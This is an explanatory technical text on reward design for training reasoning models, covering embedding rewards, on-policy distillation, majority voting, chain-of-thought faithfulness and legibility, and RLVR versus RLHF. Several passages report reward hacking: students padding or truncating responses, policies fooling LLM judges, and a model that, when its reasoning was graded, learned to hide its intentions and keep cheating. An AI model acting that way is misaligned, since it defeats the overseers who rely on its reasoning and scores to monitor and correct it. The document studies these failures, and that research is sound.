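Embedding similarity is meant to recognise paraphrases that word overlap misses. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token in its context, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar lists. *BERT as a Teacher* (2020) proposed rewards based on this similarity to replace BLEU. BERTScore, a common version, matches each token of the response with the most similar token of the reference and averages the similarities. It then does the same from reference to response and combines the two averages. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore to reward open-ended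 replies, which have no single correct wording.

The greater flexibility can also let a wrong answer score well. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) notes that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings, even though if one is the right answer, the other is completely wrong. In its experiments, which compared pairs of instructions, word overlap worked better than embeddings. For BLEUBERI's general requests, BERTScore and word overlap gave comparable results.

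### A teacher that scores every token

All of these rewards compare answers. On-policy distillation instead compares the reasoning itself with what a stronger model, the teacher, would have written. In ordinary distillation the policy, or student, copies the teacher's transcripts, so it never practises recovering from mistakes that only it would make. In on-policy distillation the student writes the rollout and the teacher scores each token of it:

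advantage of a token = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

Both probabilities are conditional on everything the student has written so far. Averaged over the student's choices, the advantage is the negative of the reverse KL, the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. The KL penalty in RLHF uses the same formula, but with a frozen earlier copy of the model in place of the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post, notes that in some training programs swapping in the teacher takes one line of code.

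Suppose a student working on the primes question starts its list with 1. The student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, so the advantage is log(0.01/0.5), or −3.9. If the student then adds its list correctly and gets 78, the remaining advantages are close to zero, because the teacher would have written much the same from that point on. With a verdict, which carries at most one bit about the whole rollout, GRPO would have penalised every token equally.

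A wrong final answer may get no penalty. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a student treats a question about how many ice cubes are in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that they melt. The teacher's scores were lowest for the tokens that began the wrong approach. The final answer got no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the text before it.

This detailed feedback greatly reduces the compute needed for training. The Qwen team compared two ways to further train an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's transcripts and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and raised the score to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and raised it to 74.4%. Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with its own setup and raised its model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps.

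These figures don't include creating the teacher. In another experiment, the lab trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Most of the reinforcement learning had gone into finding a better way to solve the problems. The copy only had to learn that method, but finding it had required the first run and its rewards for correct answers.

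A teacher's scores are also harder to memorise than a reference answer. Reinforcement learning on the same question repeatedly often teaches a model little more than the answer. Using the teacher's scores, however, the lab trained a student on a single mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, and the student came close to the teacher's performance on AIME 2024.

### Which teachers work

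In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) directly measured the value of a checker-trained teacher. They had a limited number of questions with known answers for improving a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training the small model on these questions with GRPO gave 75.9% on MATH. Using them to train an 8-billion-parameter teacher with reinforcement learning, then distilling the teacher into the small model, gave 79.3%. The same teacher without that reinforcement learning produced a student 7.8 points weaker than the distilled student with it, which is worse than training the small model directly.

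A teacher's test scores are a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers. The first was a version of the student trained with reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The second was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family with slightly better scores, and the student didn't improve at all.

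The team then used the 7-billion-parameter model to teach the model that had been through reinforcement learning. Although the teacher scored higher, the student got worse and ended up about where it had been before reinforcement learning. The student was rewarded for writing what the teacher would write, so it gave up a better way of reasoning for a more familiar one. The team thinks a teacher needs to reason in a style close to the student's and also know something the student's training hasn't already covered.

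When the student's and teacher's styles differ, developers can first fine-tune the student on transcripts from the teacher. Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 responses, and the student did better throughout the distillation that followed. In their successful runs, the overlap between the student's 16 most likely tokens and the teacher's rose from about 72% to over 91%. In the failed runs, it hardly changed.

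### Long rollouts and misleading agreement

The teacher's scores become less useful as the rollout gets longer. Li and colleagues cut off student rollouts of more than 16,000 tokens at various points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. By then the student's text was so different from anything the teacher would have written, or so far into one approach, that the teacher could do little to improve the result.

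Training showed the same limit. Students did best when rollouts were capped at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With caps of 10,000 and 15,000, their agreement with the teacher eventually collapsed. At the 15,000-token cap, students first became erratic at the end of their rollouts, then progressively earlier. This is a serious restriction for reasoning models, whose chains of thought are often longer than 7,000 tokens.

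A student can also agree closely with its teacher and still get the answer wrong. *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that 68% of the tokens in a student's responses were in wrong answers at places where student and teacher nearly agreed, so the teacher had little to correct there. This was partly because the teacher couldn't solve some of the problems itself. But on problems it solved in all four of its attempts, such tokens still made up 15% of the total, and they dominated every wrong response.

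*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that distillation helps most on failing rollouts, which seems to conflict with this. Both can be true if the useful corrections are concentrated in a few tokens. In the rollout that counted 1 as a prime, one token needed a large correction and most of the others needed none. But if the teacher doesn't correct that token, the scores on the other tokens won't show the mistake.

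*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes two more ways a bad beginning spoils the scores. The teacher's predictions may be divided between continuing the student's mistaken approach and correcting it, so its scores for the following tokens become noisy or even push the student in the wrong direction. If the student starts repeating itself, the teacher predicts more repetition, so the two models agree almost perfectly on useless text.

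*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a student can also raise its average score per token by changing the length of its responses, without getting more answers right. If a wrong rollout has a total penalty of −20 over 1,000 tokens, the average is −0.02. Adding 9,000 tokens on which the student and teacher agree raises it to −0.002. Some students therefore learned to continue almost endlessly. Others learned to write a short opening that the teacher strongly favoured and then stop before solving the problem.

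Thinking Machines Lab called the reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means the student's output is likely under the teacher. That holds for a student that matches the teacher over entire rollouts. Training usually uses a cruder version that scores each token without counting its effect on later tokens, and a student can exploit the difference.

The most common version also scores only the token that the student wrote. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that most of these scores are negative, so the student learns much more about what to avoid than about what to write. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) gives the example of a teacher and student that end their responses with different tokens. Training makes the student's end token less likely, but the student almost never writes the teacher's, so it doesn't learn to use that one either. Its responses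 then run on and become repetitive.

A teacher can give a high probability to a wrong solution, or a low probability to a right one that takes an unfamiliar route. Some variants therefore add a reward gate, in which a checker tests the final answer and the result determines whether the teacher's scores for that rollout count. This prevents some of the worst errors and keeps the token-by-token feedback, but developers again need an answer they can check.

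### Agreement with the majority

When there is no reference answer or teacher, the policy's own answers can supply a reference. The training program samples a group of rollouts, finds the most common final answer, and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that agrees with it. This majority voting doesn't need the answer key that likelihood rewards depend on. Unlike those rewards, though, it still needs a checker of sorts, because a program has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer.

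Majority voting works when correct answers match one another and mistakes differ. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. In a large group of sampled answers, the right one nearly always wins the vote, and training can raise the policy's accuracy from 40% towards 100% without anyone knowing the answer.

Yu and colleagues' comparison includes a model trained this way, with a method called TTRL. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the MATH-500 problems without their answers, and its score on them rose from 63.0% to 82.1%, the highest in the comparison. Its average over all seven benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 50.4%, compared with 53.6% with RLPR. The MATH-500 result is hard to interpret because the model was trained on the test questions, and a closely related model seems to have memorised some of them.

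When the most common answer is wrong, the same process makes the policy worse. In the eight rollouts for the primes question, the most common answer is 78, which appears three times. Those three rollouts each get an advantage of +1.29, and the other five, including the two correct ones, each get −0.77, just as they would if the answer key listed 78 by mistake. But mistakes in an answer key affect only the questions where they occur, whereas majority voting produces a wrong key for every question where the policy's most common answer is wrong, and those are the questions on which the policy most needs correcting.

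Training on votes can therefore make the policy produce its most common answer more consistently, but it can't detect when that answer is wrong. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite theoretical work that reaches the same conclusion for self-generated rewards in general, which can sharpen a model's existing knowledge but can't add new information. They also note that such rewards tend to lead to reward hacking or a collapse in output diversity.

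The collapse happens because agreement alone earns the full reward. A policy that answered 0 to every question would have a perfect score. Even in less extreme cases, each update makes the winning answer more common, so the next vote is more lopsided. Once all eight rollouts produce 78, the policy stops learning from that question and no longer generates the occasional 77 that a checker could have rewarded.

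## What becomes of reasoning that nobody grades?

When a rollout is rewarded for its final answer, training makes all the text before that answer more likely, whether or not the text led to the answer. On the primes question, a model can reach 77 through two errors that cancel. It can write a page of reasoning but would have given the same answer without it. Or it can work out the answer in a shorthand that no reader could follow. A checker that scores only the boxed answer gives all three the same score as a clear and correct addition.

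### Right answers from flawed steps

The final answer is in effect an imperfect checker of the reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. On average, sound reasoning then earns α − β more than flawed reasoning. This difference plays the same role as J, the measure of a checker's errors, and training favours sound reasoning only when it is positive. The invented figures below illustrate how much α − β depends on the question.

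| Question | α | β | α − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the primes below 20 | 0.95 | 0.02 | +0.93 |
| A yes-or-no question | 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| A question with a shortcut that usually works | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.30 |

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes the optimistic case that rewarding only the final answer also encourages correct reasoning. As the probability that correct reasoning leads to a right answer (α) approaches 1, and the probability that incorrect reasoning does (β) approaches 0, the average advantages approach those that a perfect judge of the reasoning would give. The paper acknowledges that real models fall short of this because a bias from pre-training can happen to produce right answers, and that developers often have to fine-tune a model before the argument applies.

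A weak starting model can have the opposite problem. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that training can fail to teach such a model even very simple sequences of steps. If the model usually gets the later steps wrong, a correct early step brings little reward, and a wrong one may be rewarded more often.

Lucky answers also make up a larger share of the successes on hard questions. If a policy reasons soundly only once in 100 attempts, with α at 0.95 and β at 0.02, about two thirds of its right answers come from flawed reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning in rollouts that reached the right answer, and gave lower grades on questions the model had rarely solved at the start of training. On questions the model never properly learned, the grades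 stayed low throughout.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes inside a model. They planted mistakes in school word problems and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the internal activity of OLMo-2-1B at 13 points in its training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84, with no clear trend. A classifier could tell early versions of the model from late ones using activity at the final answer token, scoring 0.93, but could hardly do so using activity during the reasoning steps. This is one very small model, and a simple classifier can miss changes, so the experiment can't support a claim as broad as the title.

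### Answers that do not depend on the reasoning

The most detailed study of unused reasoning is *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University. It defines two measures and tracks both through training.

Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. The team cuts the chain after token k, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. With the full chain of T tokens, that probability is p_T. Then

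causal importance = average of JS(pₖ, p_T) over all cuts k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and, measured in bits, at most 1. If the model gives 77 a probability of 0.9 wherever we cut the chain, causal importance is 0, because its answer was fixed before it started writing. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.9 for the second, each cut in the first half contributes 0.53 and the average is about 0.27.

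Sufficiency measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The team deletes the answer from the chain and asks another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to its conclusion, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. For example, "2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19" passes, but "List the primes and add them up" fails because a reader without the question doesn't know where to stop.

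The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, which had been trained to follow instructions but had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. The team used GRPO to train the model separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of automatically generated puzzle. The tasks included geometry, ciphers, small sudokus and matrix rotation. Each run used 20,000 examples, eight rollouts per question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

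Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. Scores that started low seldom recovered, which suggests that training mostly preserved the way the model already reasoned.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning was needed by training the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that answered immediately was on average 5 points more accurate than the one that reasoned. It was 18 points less accurate on tasks where either measure had ended high. So the low scores seem to identify tasks the model can learn without reasoning. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B's whole chain of thought for a number puzzle became "reasoning process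 here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

These results come from small models on puzzles that often need little working, and results in other settings are better. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, sufficiency generally rose during training. On the hardest problems in the MATH set, training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

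Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is true. One MATH problem asks for the area where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After training, the model wrote a long solution about a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5, which is also 4.5. The shape is wrong, but a reader can still follow the solution to the right answer, and the answer may well depend on it.

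### A few explanations or an added reward

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain solutions as if to a student. They fine-tuned the small model on these explanations but not on the final answers, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Explanations used | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
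|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. A handful of transcripts was enough to change what the outcome reward later strengthened, but this method requires a model that can already write good transcripts.

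The other remedy, which needs no transcripts, adds each rollout's causal importance or sufficiency to its reward for the right answer. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could in principle earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so the team also scored the reasoning after deleting any paraphrase of the question. Most of the improvement did not seem to come from copying.

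The added rewards made reasoning more specific, but not always more correct. A model trained for sufficiency was asked for the fewest swaps that would make the digits of 11111000000 alternate, which is three. It counted ten swaps for each of the two possible patterns, then answered −1 because it had found the same number for both.

### Why useless reasoning survives

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a blog post, argues that training often won't remove text that doesn't help, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever has accompanied reward, whether or not it caused the reward. If a policy is right 99% of the time with or without a certain paragraph, both versions earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor dropping the paragraph. It remains, like a vestigial organ, because it was there when the policy learned the task.

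The post's main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications and is rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance, and the update reinforces whatever reasoning it wrote. Later it learns to apply the rule without mentioning nationality. From then on, it gets no extra reward for stating the rule or for dropping irrelevant remarks about income or education.

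The same account explains why some rules appear in the reasoning more than others. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, a model that mentions income will probably make the right decision, so training encourages the mention. If the rule is to approve those with a negative net income, mentioning income usually leads to the wrong decision, so training suppresses it. The model can learn either rule, but its chain of thought is much less informative about the negative-income rule.

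Andy Arditi, who had worked on the loan experiment, tested the idea by making the trained model answer immediately. It followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time with its reasoning, and 73.6% or 81.3% without it, depending on the prompt. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* takes this as a sign that the reasoning was mostly unnecessary and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That reading is generous because, if the rule approved half of the applicants, guessing would score 50%. Without its reasoning, the model would then have kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

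Better evidence comes from the habit of interrupting reasoning with "Wait", which became more common during R1-Zero's training. In *Backtracking is Decorative*, researchers removed the internal signal that triggers these interruptions. Backtracking fell by about half, while accuracy stayed the same in several families of models, on mathematics and on other reasoning. However, the interruptions that remained may have been the useful ones.

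One reader of the loan post objected that useless text should mostly disappear if training also penalises length, tests the model on familiar inputs and rewards only outcomes. R1's training had no length penalty, so it didn't reward brevity. The post's author agreed that a penalty would probably work but advised against it, because a policy trained to be brief might encode meaning in its words that readers can't see. The objection limits the argument to training without such a penalty. It also shows that developers can influence the chain of thought without grading its content.

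Reasoning text that looks useless can also contribute to the answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that the models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. When researchers cut the chains off where they became hard to read, accuracy fell by 53%. Some of that loss may come from removing readable steps further on, but the drop makes it unlikely that everything after the cut was useless.

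### Reasoning that a reader cannot follow

An outcome reward gives a model no reason to use words in their ordinary sense, as long as its answers are right. Researchers disagree about how far this makes models' language drift. The discussion under *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* cites OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's writing as in ordinary web text.

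The post argues that most odd reasoning imitates human shorthand and isn't an efficient new code. DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalised length, shortened "Dog" to "Dg" in a logic puzzle, although "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when written in full words. The model also wrote a Chinese phrase with the wrong character for the right sound, a mistake people make on phonetic keyboards. A model that had invented its own compressed language would have no reason to do either.

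Other participants replied that a model's words can drift without becoming more efficient, and that this alone would make its reasoning harder to monitor. Claude models write clearer reasoning than o3, but this comparison doesn't settle the matter because Anthropic's training has directly shaped that reasoning in various ways. According to one participant, the repetitive loops in o3's reasoning appeared mostly in later safety training, so they are poor evidence about outcome rewards.

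Legibility can also mean how useful the reasoning is to someone else. In *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 99,528 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and word puzzles. They gave two weaker models longer and longer portions of each chain and measured how often those models reached the right answer. The table ranks five of the 12 reasoning models on this measure and on brevity.

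| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 11 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 3 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 7 | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 51% | 2 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 49% | 1 | 4 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that accurate models tend to be poor teachers. The evidence for this is thin. The rank correlation is −0.47, which could easily be chance with 12 models, and R1 is an exception. The ranking also covers only the problems each model had solved. The weakest model probably solved easier problems, so the weaker readers would have done better on them whatever the reasoning was like.

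A separate finding is better supported. On problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, the scores from two preference-trained reward models were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning helped a weaker model. So replacing a checker with an ordinary reward model, even one that read the chain of thought, would not be enough to make the reasoning easier to follow.

### Rewarding reasoning that another model can continue

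*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) rewards the policy for reasoning that is useful to a reader, in this case a second, frozen model. The program cuts each chain of thought at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the first part to the second model, which continues from there. The policy earns a transfer reward if the second model reaches the right answer. In the main experiment, this reward had ten times the weight of the reward for the policy's own answer.

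The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with a smaller Qwen model as the reader, and Llama 3.1 8B with a smaller Llama. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for single answers and for the most common of 64 answers.

| Model and measure | Before training | Answer reward only | With transfer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, single answers | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen, most common of 64 | 82.6% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
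| Llama, single answers | 24.8% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama, most common of 64 | 60.8% | 59.8% | 63.4% |

The transfer reward made the models' answers more consistent, but it lowered Llama's score on single answers by 5 points. With the answer reward alone, Qwen's reasoning became less useful to the second model late in training, even though Qwen's own accuracy held steady. This is direct evidence that rewarding answers can fail to improve reasoning.

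The method still relies on a checker and a reference answer, and it rewards flawed chains that lead the second model to the right answer. A policy might also learn to state its answer early and pad the rest of the chain, since the second model would then only have to copy that answer.

### Whether to grade the chain of thought

Developers could instead have a judge score the quality of the reasoning. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) scores each chain of reasoning for its coherence, its relevance to the question and answer, and the model's confidence, without using the reference answer.

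Sampling several outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and keeping the one with the best-scoring reasoning raised accuracy on a set of preference questions from 67.2% to 78.6%. Nearly all of that gain came from the coherence score, which was assigned by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, gained less than a point. Training Llama with the scores raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.8 points, so scoring the reasoning can provide a useful signal.

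One reason not to grade reasoning is the familiar one that a policy can learn to exploit step scores. Another is that developers read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing, including whether it is cheating, and this works best if the model has never been rewarded for making its reasoning look good. If a judge's score counts toward the reward, a policy can raise that reward by reasoning better or by writing what the judge likes, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a little grading of this kind improved a model, but too much taught it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

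How serious this is probably depends on what the grade rewards. A penalty for stating a plan to cheat obviously encourages the model to stop stating it. Rewards for causal importance or transfer depend on how the reasoning affects an answer, so pleasant wording alone won't earn them. But they still change how the model writes, and the experiments with them measured clarity and accuracy, not whether a model would keep revealing an intention to cheat. Fine-tuning on good explanations beforehand avoids a grader during reinforcement learning, but the model may also learn to omit whatever the explanations leave out.

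Developers who intend to leave the reasoning ungraded sometimes grade it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. OpenAI found similar mistakes in its own training and judged them unlikely to have done much harm. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a Redwood reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern.

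Even without such errors, a reward for the final answer can affect the style of the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. Developers can at least test whether the reward depends directly on the reasoning. Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought in a random sample of rollouts and checking whether the reward changes.

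## If it is harder, why do developers reward final answers?

Developers seldom have good transcripts of reasoning, but rewarding the final answer lets them train on any hard problem whose answer they can check. *DeepSeek-R1* lists hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power as the requirements for this kind of training, not large-scale human annotation. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek-AI valued at $202,000, not counting the cost of the base model.

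R1-Zero improved most on the hardest problems. On the top difficulty level of the MATH set, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. It also used words that signal checking or revision, such as "verify" and "mistake", five to seven times as often, although it was not rewarded for using them.

### The limits of imitation

DeepSeek-AI's claim that imitation limits a model to what people have written is a little too strong. If many writers make different mistakes, a model that learns the most common next step may make fewer mistakes than any of them. But the model has no examples of methods that none of them used. Copying a stronger model has a similar limit.

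Su and colleagues tried both approaches on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 30,000 questions with reference answers in each of two areas.

| Training | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers, without reasoning | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Reward for matching the reference answer | 57.2% | 24.2% |

The reward was far more useful in mathematics, where working through a problem helps. It was hardly better than copying the answers in the college subjects, which include law and medicine. Many of those questions may test knowledge more than reasoning, and rules for matching answers often fail on longer ones.

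A checker doesn't need to solve the problems it checks. When Su and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, the small model reached 62.7% in mathematics, while the judge scored only 47.4% on the same test. The judge could recognise right answers because it was given the reference answers. But it also graded the test, so part of the gain may come from the small model learning to write answers that this judge accepts.

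Developers can also reuse checkable questions many times. Lambert notes that supervised fine-tuning usually goes through its examples once or twice, while RLVR can go through a small set hundreds or thousands of times. The policy writes new rollouts on every RLVR pass.

### Does the training add new ability?

Many researchers doubt that RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They think it mostly sharpens the model, so that it usually gives solutions it used to find only occasionally. Lambert describes RLVR similarly, and Verma titles a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". This view is compatible with DeepSeek-AI's explanation that R1-Zero's base model could already produce plausible solutions and reinforcement learning selected the good ones.

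Researchers usually test the claim with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of doing so within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

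According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that standard RLVR often raised pass@1 but left pass@k at large k no higher than the base model's, and sometimes lower. The 2026 paper attributes this to the groups in which every rollout fails, which tend to come from the problems that most require new reasoning.

The same paper argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if developers use a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. A policy that can't yet solve a hard problem may learn a necessary step from an easier one. The paper's test for new ability is whether previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts.

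This test is less reliable when answers are short enough to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A base model may therefore "solve" some problems at large k through lucky guesses or flawed reasoning, in which case the test would exaggerate what the model could already do.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) looked for the source of the gains in a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained a copy with GRPO and then built a hybrid of the two models. At each step, if the two models' most likely tokens differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice. Otherwise it samples from the base model. The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model.

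| Problems solved | Base model | Hybrid | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 10.0% | 18.4% | 19.3% |
| AIME, at least once in 16 attempts | 30.0% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| MATH-500, one attempt | 71.1% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, at least once in 16 attempts | 82.9% | 94.5% | 94.7% |

On AIME, the hybrid recovered about 90% of the gain from training. Each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes after it. The hybrid's responses were almost as long as the trained model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's.

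Some of the gain had little to do with mathematics. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its AIME score to 13.2%, an increase equal to about a third of the total gain. The later borrowed tokens contributed more, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce their effect.

Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening directly with power sampling, which raises the base model's probability for each complete response to the fourth power. If one response is twice as likely as another, it becomes 16 times as likely. Power sampling improved MATH-500 scores by 2 to 4 points but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The method only approximates the sharpened probabilities, and on AIME it often produced repetitive or unfinished responses, so a better version might improve scores more.

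These results are evidence against the simplest form of the sharpening claim, in which training just makes the base model's most likely responses even more likely. They fit a weaker form, in which the base model can carry out most of a solution but often makes the wrong choice at a few important points. The trained model also appears to have lost variety, since with 256 attempts it solved 61.4% of the AIME problems, while the hybrid solved 67.5%.

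The study used the step-460 checkpoint of a model with 4 billion parameters. R1-Zero was far larger and trained for 10,400 steps, so this experiment doesn't establish a limit on what longer training could add. Sharpening is also useful in itself, because someone who asks a question usually wants the first answer to be right and can't pick the right one out of 256 without a way to check them.

### Why not use RLHF for reasoning models?

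RLHF doesn't need a checkable answer, and developers do apply it to reasoning models, usually alongside checkers. Lambert writes that reasoning models are still trained with large amounts of RLHF. Verma describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching form, preference training as teaching taste, and RLVR as teaching judgment.

DeepSeek-AI built R1 in several stages, and its scores show what each one contributed. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows precise instructions. In ArenaHard, another language model judges the answers to open-ended requests.

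| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, rule-based rewards only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on a few thousand transcripts | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| After the final stage, with reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

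Imitation made the model much better at following instructions but worse at mathematics than R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning then made up most of the difference. The largest gain in the final stage was on ArenaHard, though that result needs some caution because DeepSeek-AI had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect the preferences for its helpfulness reward model. R1-Zero still beat the finished R1 on a Chinese mathematics competition, by 88.1 to 78.8.

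To apply RLHF to a reasoning model, the training program sends the reward model only the prompt and the reply, without the chain of thought. Suppose the policy writes four explanations of opportunity cost, and the reward model scores the replies at 2, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO converts these scores into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Each advantage applies to the whole rollout, including the unscored chain of thought.

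For helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI graded only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. For safety, it used a second reward model, trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe". That model scored the chain of thought as well as the reply. Grading the reasoning, for safety or anything else, may make it less useful for monitoring.

Hiding the reasoning from the reward model doesn't make the reward model more reliable. In one of DeepSeek-AI's runs, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell, which is why R1's training used preference rewards only briefly.

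Stronger judges can have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies learned to exploit judges of every size when the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first. Policies trained with judges that did reason scored well even with the separate, stronger judge used for evaluation, but they had learned to fool that judge too. One of them won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

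More recent recipes use separate rewards for different kinds of work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each area, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each expert goes through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, with rewards suited to its area. A single model then learns from the experts through on-policy distillation, so a preference reward for one area doesn't conflict with a checker for another in the same reinforcement learning run.

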